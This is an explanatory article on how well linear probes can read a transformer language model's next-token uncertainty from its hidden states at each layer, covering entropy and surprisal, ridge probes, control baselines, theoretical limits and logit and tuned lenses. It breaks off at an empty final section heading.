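# Linear decodability of predictive uncertainty across layers in transformer language models

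## Next-token uncertainty, hidden states and linear probes

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability may fall almost entirely on one token or spread over thousands, and this spread is the model's predictive uncertainty. The network produces the distribution only at its last step, but a weighted sum of its internal values many layers earlier can often predict how spread out the distribution will be. Researchers call this weighted sum a linear probe. Linear decodability is how well the best probe predicts the uncertainty on text not used to fit its weights.

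### From a token to a distribution

Almost all current language models are transformers. In a decoder-only transformer, the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that researchers still use as a standard test case, is a convenient example.

To process the last token of an unfinished sentence, the model looks it up in an embedding table, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry, and adds a second vector that marks the position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each layer updates at this position. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention block compares the current vector with those at earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward block then uses only the vector at this position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix,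 applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The hidden state at a given layer is the sum of the token and position vectors and the outputs of all the blocks so far.

Three more steps follow the last layer, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives their formulas. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, or logits. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

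Every property of the distribution is therefore a function of the last hidden state, so the uncertainty there can be computed exactly by running the last three steps, without a probe. Halfway up the network, the hidden state alone doesn't determine the uncertainty, because the remaining layers can still draw information from earlier positions. The state at layer 6 only has to hold what those layers will need from it.

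### Three measures that come apart

Predictive entropy is H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) uses base 2, which gives entropy in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for GPT-2's vocabulary it cannot exceed ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats. The exponential of the entropy in nats is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same entropy, an interpretation also given in *Lapras* (2026), a paper on time-series language models.

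Token loss, or surprisal, is −ln p(x), where x is the token that actually came next. Output confidence is simply the largest p(v).

Two distributions show how far these can diverge. In the first, two tokens have probability 0.5 each. In the second, one token has probability 0.5 and fifty others have probability 0.01 each.

| | Two tokens at 0.5 | One at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
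| Predictive entropy | 0.69 nats | 2.65 nats |
| Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | 2 | about 14 |
| Token loss if a token at 0.5 comes next | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Token loss if a token at 0.01 comes next | (none) | 4.61 nats |

If one token has probability 0.5 and 50 others have probability 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 50 × 0.01 × 4.61, or about 2.65 nats. Entropy is the model's expected loss if its own probabilities are right. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022) defines it this way. The paper also places output confidence in the same family, since minus the log of the top probability is the Rényi entropy of infinite order. This is the smallest loss any token could give. The ordinary entropy is never lower than this, but it can be much higher. With the top probability fixed at 0.5, the entropy of a GPT-2 prediction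 can lie anywhere from 0.69 to about 6.1 nats, depending on how the other half of the probability is distributed.

Loss and entropy agree on average only when real text follows the model's probabilities. A model that is confidently wrong has low entropy and high loss at the same position. So a probe for entropy predicts a quantity that can already be computed from the model's output, while a probe for loss could in principle pick up signs of error that the output does not show. Testing whether any probe does so requires statistical controls for output confidence.

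Next-token entropy depends a good deal on the kind of text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats when Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own chat responses, and 1.74 nats when it processed ordinary web text. If a probing dataset mixes the two, a probe could score well by detecting which kind of text the model is processing.

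### Looking forward and looking back

At position t, the model has read token t and is predicting token t+1. Predictive entropy at this position measures uncertainty about token t+1, while the loss on token t is computed from the prediction made at position t−1. Pimentel and colleagues, who study human readers, call the corresponding effects anticipatory and responsive. The two were separable in their data, where entropy significantly predicted reading times in three of four datasets and did better than surprisal in two of those.

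A hidden state may encode the surprisal of the incoming token or the entropy of the coming prediction. The model could compute surprisal by using attention to retrieve the previous position's state, which already favours some continuations, and comparing it with the actual token in a later block. G. and Lindsey looked for both quantities at layer 21 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted hidden states into bins by surprisal and averaged the states within each bin, then repeated the process for entropy. In both cases, the averages traced an ordered curve through the space of hidden states.

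The forum post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports a least-squares probe on Llama-3.2-1B that uses the hidden state at position t to estimate the logit the model assigned to token t at position t−1. The target therefore concerns a prediction the model has already made, although the title suggests a forecast. It is a raw logit rather than a softmax probability.

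Incoming surprisal and predictive entropy are also correlated. G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, appended one token chosen from different ranks of the model's distribution, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. The relative change in entropy rose roughly linearly with the token's surprisal compared with its expected value. A probe fitted on incoming surprisal should therefore score above zero on predictive entropy, even if the hidden state holds no separate forecast of that entropy.

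Work on catching errors usually targets the loss on token t+1. The state at position t cannot contain the identity of a token that has not arrived, so even a perfect probe could only predict the expected loss. Because the randomness of the next token limits the probe's score, a modest score on this target does not mean the same thing as a modest score on entropy.

### The other entropies

Several papers plot "entropy" against layer depth but use the term for how widely the hidden states are spread, not for uncertainty about the next token. *Layer by Layer* (2025) uses matrix-based entropy, which is computed from the N × N matrix of inner products between N hidden states. Dividing the matrix's eigenvalues by their sum gives numbers that can be treated as a probability distribution. The Rényi or Shannon entropy of that distribution is large when the states spread over many directions and small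 when a few directions dominate.

Matrix entropy describes a set of states at one layer, whereas predictive entropy belongs to one position in the text and has the same value whichever layer a probe tries to recover it from. Matrix entropy and probe accuracy need not follow similar curves across layers. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the matrix entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts high at the first layer, drops sharply and climbs to a peak around layer 27. This curve doesn't show at which layer a probe could predict the model's next-token uncertainty.

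Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimate the entropy of hidden states by training a small network to compress them into binary codes and computing the entropy of the codes. In Llama-3.2-1B, this entropy rises with depth and, up to a saturation point, with the number of preceding tokens. More context generally makes the next token easier to predict, so the entropy of the hidden states can grow while uncertainty about the next token shrinks.

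*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) treats next-token entropy as a coarse-grained version of the entropy of the representation space, because many different states lead to the same next token. It reports a roughly linear relation between representation-space entropy and the model's average loss. At the level of single tokens, however, the link between the geometry of the states and uncertainty looks weak. King and colleagues measured how sharply the path of hidden states bends from token to token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and found that this curvature correlated with next-token entropy at about r = 0.15 at most.

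### How a linear probe works

The procedure begins with a frozen model. The researcher runs it over a corpus and saves, for every token position i, the hidden state h(i) at one layer and the target y(i), say the predictive entropy that the full model went on to produce. The probe predicts ŷ = w·h + b, with one weight per coordinate and an intercept. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

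Σ (y(i) − w·h(i) − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares.

The ridge penalty limits the spurious weight a probe can place on directions along which the hidden states vary little. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) rewrites the problem along the principal directions of the hidden states, where it splits into separate one-dimensional problems. The weight on each direction is c / (s² + λ/n), where c is the covariance between the target and the states' coordinate along that direction, s² is the variance along it, λ is the penalty strength, and n is the number of samples. Even if a direction is unrelated to the target, sampling noise gives it a covariance of about s·σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the target. Least squares therefore assigns it a weight of about σ/(s√n), which grows as s shrinks. Ridge regression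 stops this growth because the divisor can never fall below λ/n.

Researchers normally choose λ using only the training data. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which probes for facts about places and dates, selects it from twenty or more values by cross-validation, and also standardises the coordinates using only the training portion. For text, the held-out portion should consist of whole documents, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and a random split of positions would put near-duplicates in both the training and held-out portions.

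A common score for probes is R² on held-out data, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to that of always guessing the training mean. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) uses this form rather than a plain correlation because it can be interpreted as the share of variance explained. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and negative scores have no lower limit. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), one probe for nesting depth scored 0.08 on familiar sequences and −3.25 on longer ones.

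Spearman's rank correlation measures only whether the probe puts positions in the right order. A probe that overestimates every entropy by exactly three nats still gets a rank correlation of 1, but its R² would be very poor. Rank correlation is enough if the goal is to flag the least certain tokens, but R² is needed if the goal is to recover the entropy itself. Studies in this area that report different measures are hard to compare, because a value of 0.5 on one has no fixed equivalent on the other.

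Fitting a separate probe at each layer gives a depth profile, which shows where a good linear readout exists. Because each probe has its own weights, the profile does not show whether the same direction carries the information at every layer. Its highest score also slightly overestimates that layer's performance, since picking the best of many noisy scores favours those that are high by chance.

### Basic safeguards

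The easiest check is to fit the probe on shuffled labels. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) did this on GPT-2 small, training the probe to predict token loss and scoring it by a rank correlation that controls for output confidence and activation norm. The correlation averaged 0.014 over ten shuffles, compared with 0.292 for the real labels. This rules out the fitting procedure as the source of the correlation, but the probe could still have found a real but uninteresting shortcut.

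Token identity is the plainest such shortcut. After "Los" the field of likely next tokens is narrow and after "the" it is wide, whatever the rest of the sentence contains, and a hidden state carries traces of its own token even in a network that has learned nothing. Hence the comparison with an untrained network of the same design. For this purpose the target should remain the trained model's entropy, because the untrained network's own predictions are close to uniform and pose a different problem. (An untrained probe on a trained network, which Carmichael also reports, is a much weaker test.)

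In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that a probe on an untrained model can be almost as accurate as one on a trained model. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates the dominance of transformers, for parts of speech. A linear probe on its second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, and the same probe on an untrained version reached 96.3%.

Their remedy was the control task, which gives each word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much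 weaker evidence about the hidden states. This is a major reason for keeping probes linear.

Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to extract near the input. Differences across layers in how accurately a probe predicts uncertainty could likewise reflect how easily it can extract word identity, rather than how well each layer encodes uncertainty.

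*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects to this design because assigning each word a fixed random label creates an unnatural task that a pure memoriser solves best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which depends less on the probe's settings. It is perhaps more practical to match the control to the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave every position a random label and another shuffled the real labels within each position. A natural counterpart for predictive entropy is to measure how much a probe improves on a baseline that predicts the average entropy following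 each token type.

The amount of data should be checked separately, because a probe has as many weights as the hidden state has dimensions. Carmichael uses 350 tokens per dimension as a standard. This was too few for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small Alibaba model with 896 dimensions. Its score stayed near the detection floor below 450 tokens per dimension and reached its normal level only above 600, or about 540,000 tokens. The low scores barely varied between repeated fits, so tight error bars don't show that there is enough data. Comparing a small and a large model at equal token counts can also produce a difference that comes only from the number of tokens per dimension.

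A probe that passes all of these checks shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the model uses it. Emneby and colleagues demonstrated this on Llama-2-7B with probes for people's birth years, fitted on 8,000 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The least-squares probe fitted its data much better than the ridge probe, with a mean squared error of 0.07 against 0.25. The researchers then took the hidden states for two people and exchanged their components along each probe's direction. Exchanging along the least-squares direction left the model's answers as far from the new birth decade as no exchange, while exchanging along the ridge direction cut the error roughly in half.

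## What the mathematics of a transformer does and does not guarantee

The last hidden state determines a transformer's predictive entropy exactly, but the architecture does not make that entropy a linear function of the state. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the state contains all the information needed to compute the entropy. The probe's score can also rise or fall between layers while the amount of that information stays the same.

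### Linear logits, nonlinear entropy

Let x be the last hidden state after layer normalisation, and w(v) the unembedding's row for token v. The logit z(v) is the dot product w(v)·x, so the logits are linear in x. Putting the log of the softmax, ln p(v) = z(v) − ln Σ exp(z(u)), into the definition of entropy gives

H = ln Σ exp(z(u)) − Σ p(v) z(v).

Entropy is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits minus the probability-weighted mean logit. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both terms equally, so entropy depends only on the differences between logits.

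A linear probe on x can recover some properties of the distribution exactly. For example, the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is (w(a) − w(b))·x. Entropy is harder to recover because it is highest when all the logits are equal and falls whichever way they move apart. A linear function can't behave this way, because if it falls in one direction, it rises in the opposite one.

The slope of the entropy has the same problem. The derivative of entropy with respect to z(v) is −p(v)(z(v) − m), where m is the probability-weighted mean logit. Raising the leading token's logit therefore lowers the entropy, while raising a logit below the mean increases it. The direction in x that increases entropy depends on which token is ahead, but a probe has to use the same direction at every position.

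A linear probe can fail completely even with a vocabulary of only two tokens, A and B. Suppose the last state is a single number z, the logit of A minus the logit of B, and z is −4, 0 or 4 equally often.

| z | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) | Best linear probe on z | Best linear probe on z and its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
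| 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The covariance between z and the entropy is zero because the two confident cases cancel. The best slope is therefore zero, so the probe predicts the average every time and its R² is 0. If |z| is added as a second coordinate, the probe 0.69 − 0.15|z| fits every case and R² rises to 1. The second coordinate adds no information, since |z| can be computed from z.

The exact cancellation depends on the symmetry of the data. If z is 4 half the time, 0 a third of the time and −4 a sixth of the time, a probe on z alone gets an R² of 0.10. If −4 never occurs, the R² rises to 1. A good score on real text therefore does not prove that the model has a separate coordinate for magnitude. The probe on |z| fits perfectly partly because the example uses only two values of |z|. At |z| = 8, the true entropy is 0.003 nats, but that probe predicts −0.51.

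In a real vocabulary, the identity of the most likely token corresponds to the sign. A confident state can favour any of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and favouring each one moves x in a different direction, although 768 coordinates cannot produce every pattern of logits.

### Normalisation and vector length

The softmax computes probabilities directly from the logits, so it does not require a separate magnitude coordinate. The final layer normalisation is one reason a model might still have one.

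Multiplying every logit by the same factor above 1 lowers the entropy, unless the logits are all equal. A model cannot sharpen its predictions this way by lengthening the last hidden state, because normalisation divides the state by its standard deviation, and doubling the state doubles both. In GPT-2 small, the normalised vector always has a length of about √768, or 27.7, before the learned rescaling.

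What the model can change is how much of this fixed length lies in directions that affect the logits. Suppose the state has a component of length a in directions that the unembedding uses and a component of length n in a direction that it ignores. Leaving aside the learned rescaling and shift, normalisation turns the useful length into 27.7 × a/√(a² + n²). Raising n from zero to 1.73a halves it, and every logit halves too. In the two-token example, a logit difference of 4 becomes 2 and the entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.37 nats. A linear probe could pick up n as a sign of uncertainty even though the unembedding gives it no weight. (Stolfo and colleagues study neurons that work roughly like this, called entropy neurons.)

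Normalisation also makes probing the raw state a different test from probing the normalised state. It divides the state at each position by that state's own standard deviation, which varies across positions, so a linear probe on the raw state cannot reproduce the division with one fixed set of weights.

Because the output need not depend on every coordinate of the final state, two models can make identical predictions and still differ in how well a linear probe recovers the entropy of those predictions. For example, one model could store z alone and the other both z and |z|, with an unembedding that gives |z| zero weight. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models give the same next-token distribution for every text exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their final states and unembeddings that affect the output. The remaining parts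 of the states can differ arbitrarily.

If two models have the same width and exactly equal output distributions, and one model's final states and unembedding differences each span its whole space, then a single invertible linear map connects the two models' complete final states. Any probe on one model's final states then has an exact equivalent on the other's, so the best unpenalised probes get equal scores. But separately trained models are unlikely to have exactly equal distributions, and the theorem does not constrain earlier layers.

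### How a probe's score can rise with depth

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced layer-by-layer probing with a puzzle about information. By the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z has no more mutual information with X than Y has. Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network computes its output from the previous layer alone, so later layers cannot contain more information about the input image or its label than earlier ones. Yet on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last.

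The data processing inequality does not apply across layers to the state at a single position, because each layer also draws on the states at earlier positions. At the embedding stage, the state contains only a token and its position, so even an unrestricted decoder could do no better than the average entropy for that token at that position. Attention then adds information from earlier positions, and by the later layers the state at position t depends on the whole prefix up to t, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains for decoder-only models. The inequality still applies to the states at positions 1 to t taken together, since each layer computes the new set from the old one.

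*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. Attention therefore brings complete information about the prompt into that state. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It cannot be zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts. If they differ at an early token, for example, one attention head can attend almost entirely to that token. Random initialisation therefore avoids the zero set with probability one, and the paper shows that gradient descent never moves the model onto it. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts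 had the same state.

A decoder with unlimited computing power could thus identify the prompt from one vector, rerun the model and obtain the entropy. The argument should also apply to intermediate layers after the first attention block, since a transformer with its top layers removed is still a transformer. If so, a probe's score can keep improving many layers after the vector first contains enough information to determine the entropy.

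This guarantee has little practical use, though. Two states count as different no matter how small the gap between them, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that deliberate quantisation can create collisions. Their efficient algorithm for recovering a prompt uses the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

What matters for a probe is how much information it can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Usable information is the reduction in the best achievable prediction loss when predictors from V receive X:

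I(X → Y) = min E[−ln f(Y)] − min E[−ln f(Y | X)],

where both minima run over V. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance ½, this equals R² times the variance of Y. In the two-token example, the usable information about entropy is 0 from z and about 0.08 from z and |z|, although the two have the same Shannon information.

Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) makes the same point about later layers of a neural network and shows that usable information is a lower bound on mutual information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, an earlier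 transformer, whose representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence but are much more useful to the models that receive them.

A feed-forward block can do this for entropy with very few neurons. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and sends large negative ones close to zero. If one neuron receives z and another receives −z, their outputs therefore add up to nearly |z|. The sum is 0 when z is 0, and 4.00 when z is 4 or −4. If the block writes this sum into a spare coordinate of the residual stream, the probe's R² rises from 0 to 1.

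Untrained layers can make information easier to decode linearly. In a small digit classifier, Alain and Bengio found that random weights alone reduced the error of linear probes from 8% to 2%. A rise in probe accuracy with depth therefore does not necessarily mean that training has built a representation of uncertainty.

### How the score can fall near the output

Alain and Bengio's image networks end in a linear classifier for the same labels that their probes predict, so training directly pushes the last layer to make those labels linearly separable. Training a language model puts this kind of pressure on the logits, but it does not directly push the last layer to make entropy linearly decodable.

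Suppose a middle layer contains z and |z|, and a late block adds −|z| to the second coordinate. The probe's R² drops from 1 to 0, but the state still determines the entropy because z is intact. The same would happen in a narrow layer that passed on only z. Training might lead to this removal because, under normalisation, a leftover coordinate takes up part of the state's fixed length and shrinks the logits. Removing it once no later block uses it would let the model make sharper predictions.

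The magnitude coordinate could also remain but become harder to isolate. Late blocks may add large components that favour particular tokens, and if these overlap with the magnitude direction, the probe has to cancel them out. With limited data or a strong ridge penalty, the probe's held-out score can then fall even if a perfect linear readout still exists.

Even if a probe recovers predictive entropy less accurately at the last layer, the state there still contains the information, because the model computes its output from that state alone. This guarantee does not extend to token loss, because signs of an error in earlier layers may no longer be readable in the last one.

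### Reading a posterior from a subspace

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they ask whether a brain circuit represents uncertainty. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) proposes a framework for this problem called the functional information bottleneck. It concerns Bayesian posteriors, which are probability distributions over a hidden quantity given some inputs. If a decoder recovers the posterior from a network's activity, the activity is sufficient for the posterior. But a network that merely copied its inputs would also pass this test if the decoder were powerful enough to do the inference itself. Kalburge and Lengyel call this the readout fallacy.

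They therefore also test how much information about the input the representation retains. A strong probabilistic representation encodes the posterior and discards everything irrelevant to it. A weak one retains other information, but the posterior can be read from a linear subspace, and the rest lies in directions that don't affect the readout. Since mutual information is hard to estimate in neural networks, they compare trained decoders: a linear and a nonlinear one for the posterior, and a nonlinear one for the inputs.

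Kalburge and Lengyel applied this to small networks on three tasks. In the first, networks estimated a stimulus from two noisy groups of 50 simulated neurons. In the second, they estimated the sum of two stimuli. In the third, a recurrent network with 13 hidden units tracked a changing value from noisy measurements. None of the networks formed a strong representation, and the weak form did not appear consistently. On the first task, a linear decoder worked well, but it also worked on copied inputs. On the second, the gap between the linear and nonlinear decoders did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks. The tracking network showed little sign of a linear code.

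These results are a reason not to assume that good performance produces a readable posterior, but they provide little direct evidence about language models. The experiments included no transformers, and the networks learned to give single estimates under a squared-error loss, whereas a language model learns to output a distribution.

If the posterior is the model's own next-token distribution, a language model's last state automatically meets the weak definition, because the framework's linear decoder applies a softmax to a linear function of the activity, and the unembedding has the same form. The last state is not strictly minimal, however, since it almost surely still identifies the prompt. Being able to decode the distribution this way also does not imply that its entropy is linearly decodable. In the two-token example, a linear map of z followed by a softmax gives the full distribution,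 but a linear probe recovers nothing about the entropy from z. Before the last layer, even the distribution is not guaranteed to have a linear readout.

### Does hidden-state entropy bound predictive entropy?

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUE*, claim a more direct link between intermediate layers and the output. Their first proposition states that, for a layer b close enough to the top, the entropy of the hidden state is approximately an upper bound on predictive entropy:

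H(y) ≲ H(h) + δ,

where y is the next token, h is the state at layer b and δ is a small constant. Both entropies are averages over plausible settings of the model's weights.

For discrete variables, the chain rule gives an inequality of this kind, H(y) ≤ H(h) + H(y | h). The proposition needs two further assumptions, one of which is that the next token is independent of everything else given h and the weights. This is true of the last layer's state but generally false for earlier layers, because the remaining attention blocks still use information from other positions.

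The other assumption, that H(y | h) is very small, is the more serious problem. Gao, Gong and colleagues justify it by noting that higher layers become increasingly informative about the output. But y is a token drawn from the model's distribution, so its entropy given the complete prompt is exactly the predictive entropy. A hidden state computed from the prompt contains no more information about y than the prompt does, so on average H(y | h) is at least as large as the predictive entropy at every layer. H(y | h) can therefore be very small only if the model is almost always certain. That may be a reasonable assumption for a chat model processing its own responses, where G. and Lindsey found a median entropy close to zero, but not for ordinary web text.

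The failure is easy to see for a single prompt. With the prompt and weights fixed, the hidden state is a single vector, so its entropy is zero. If that vector gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the predictive entropy is 0.69 nats, so δ must be at least 0.69 and the bound reduces to the statement that predictive entropy is no greater than itself.

Hidden states are also continuous, and Gao, Gong and colleagues define their entropy with a probability density. This kind of entropy can be negative and depends on the scale of the vector, so the chain-rule argument no longer works. Halving every coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional state lowers its entropy by about 2,839 nats. At the last layer, normalisation would cancel the halving, so the predictions would stay the same.

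FLUE, the practical method, does not depend on the bound being true. It mixes the states from several similar layers with random weights and uses the variation between mixtures as a measure of uncertainty. A further proposition equates this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, in the limit where the layers' states point in the same direction and the weights' concentration parameter goes to infinity. But in that limit the mixing weights stop varying while dropout remains random, so it is hard to see how the two could match.

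FLUE's uncertainty scores nevertheless correlated strongly with those of a method that needs repeated inference. After a trained sequence model combined the token scores, FLUE's AUROC on TriviaQA averaged 0.808 across eight models. AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Semantic entropy, which compares several generated answers, scored 0.767 on the same questions. It did better than FLUE on the biomedical BioASQ questions, with 0.867 to FLUE's 0.807. These results are evidence that FLUE can detect errors, but the correlation does not establish an upper bound.

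*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with an author in common, is more careful. It lists the small conditional entropy as an assumption and does not claim that mixtures of layers are exact samples from a posterior over the model's weights. It passes each mixture through the final normalisation and unembedding, averages the resulting distributions and computes the entropy of the average. With enough samples, this converges to the entropy of the distribution that the mixing procedure defines. That distribution may differ from the model's own, and its entropy can be lower if the intermediate layers favour one token more strongly than the last layer does.

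## How uncertainty readouts change from layer to layer

Few published studies measure how well predictive entropy itself can be decoded at each layer. Most layer-by-layer measurements use a related target, such as the model's score for the previous token, the identity of the next token or the correctness of an answer, and the best layer varies with the target.

### Probes and correlations at each layer

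Jacob Drori's forum post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports R² at each layer for a least-squares probe that predicts the logit of the token just read. R² was above 0.6 in the second half of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, except at the last layer. The post doesn't specify the text used or mention a held-out split, so overfitting may have inflated these values.

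This backward-looking target is a raw logit, so adding 5 to every logit at a position would raise the target by 5 without changing any probability. Some of the R² could therefore come from the general level of the logits, and some from token identity, if common tokens tend to get higher logits than rare ones.

A reader commented that, judging from the plots, the fit could also be quadratic. If the points do follow a curve, the hidden state may contain more information about the logit than the linear R² reflects. Curvature would affect a rank correlation less, as long as the curve keeps rising.

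Drori ran the test to explain why Llama-3.2-1B's hidden states, after fine-tuning, linearly encode the order in which the model received its training data. Drori suggests that a readable loss signal could produce this result if the model has lower loss on recent data.

*How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?*, a post about GPT-2 small, compares hidden states with the uncertainty of the next-token prediction. It uses 100 short texts, 1,539 tokens in all, and finds the first principal component of the hidden states at each layer, which is the direction along which they vary most. It then tries to predict each state's position along this direction from the model's output, using either the entropy alone or the entropy with the variance and skewness of the output, and scores the predictions by Spearman correlation.

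| Layer | Entropy alone | All three output features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| 6 | −0.55 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −0.55 | 0.59 |
| 11 | −0.53 | 0.65 |
| 12 | −0.57 | 0.64 |

This is the reverse of probing, but with a single predictor the correlation is equally strong in both directions. The first principal component is a weighted sum of hidden-state coordinates. A probe fitted to entropy could use the same weights, so with enough data it should do at least roughly as well. The middle column is therefore a rough lower limit on how well a linear probe could rank positions by entropy, and it hardly changes from layer 6 onwards. The steady rise with depth that the post describes comes from the other two output features. At layer 0 the limit is not very informative, because the direction of greatest variation among the embeddings may not be the one most related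 to entropy.

However, the evidence is weak. The texts range from code to philosophy, so the first component could reflect the kind of text. About two tokens per dimension is also far too little data to fit a proper probe. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under the site's rule against text written with a language model.

Several other studies come close to measuring how well a model's entropy can be decoded at each layer, but they differ in what they predict or what they predict it from. King and colleagues predicted entropy from curvature, not from the hidden states themselves. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) fits a linear regression at every layer, but to predict people's response times and the entropy of their answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), linear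 probes on Qwen3-1.7B recover entire next-token distributions at each layer and position, but these are the distributions of simple predictors, such as one that uses only the previous token, rather than the model's own.

### Reading a provisional prediction with a lens

Lens methods take a different approach. They turn an intermediate state into a distribution over the vocabulary, as though the network had stopped there. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own final steps directly to the state h at some layer:

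z = U · LN(h),

where z is the vector of logits, LN is the final layer normalisation and U is the unembedding. The method needs no training, but it assumes that intermediate layers already use the directions the unembedding expects.

The tuned lens drops that assumption by adding a trained affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) for each layer:

z = U · LN((I + A)h + b).

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's distribution q close to the model's final distribution p. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), which is the extra expected loss from predicting with q instead of p when tokens are drawn from p. If A and b are zero, the tuned lens reduces to the logit lens.

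The logit lens and a trained lens can give very different results on the same states. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens ranked the model's eventual top token first, from a vocabulary of around 100,000, at about 20% of positions after layer 1. The logit lens almost never did so until the final layers. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that information about the eventual prediction is present from the start, in directions that don't line up with the unembedding. They are probably right, but reaching 20% at layer 1 may not require much context, since a trained lens can learn common word pairs such as "of the".

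Across the eight models, the share rose from 20% to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the network. The lens's set of leading candidates kept narrowing through all the later layers.

A lens estimates which tokens are likely, so the entropy of its distribution at a given layer can be a poor estimate of the final entropy, even when the final entropy is easy to predict from that layer. Suppose two kinds of context produce nearly the same state at layer 6, and later attention blocks separate them. The final distribution puts almost all its probability on token A in one case and on token B in the other. The best lens prediction at layer 6 gives each token a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. The final entropy is close to zero in both cases, so a probe fitted to final entropy would correctly predict a value near zero from the same state.

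More generally, an ideal tuned lens would overestimate the final entropy on average wherever the same state can lead to different final distributions. For a given state, the lens distribution with the lowest average divergence is the average of those final distributions. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this average is at least as high as the average of their entropies. A real tuned lens is limited to an affine map, so its entropy may be higher or lower than the ideal. The logit lens has no training objective to tie its entropy to the final value.

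### How provisional predictions settle

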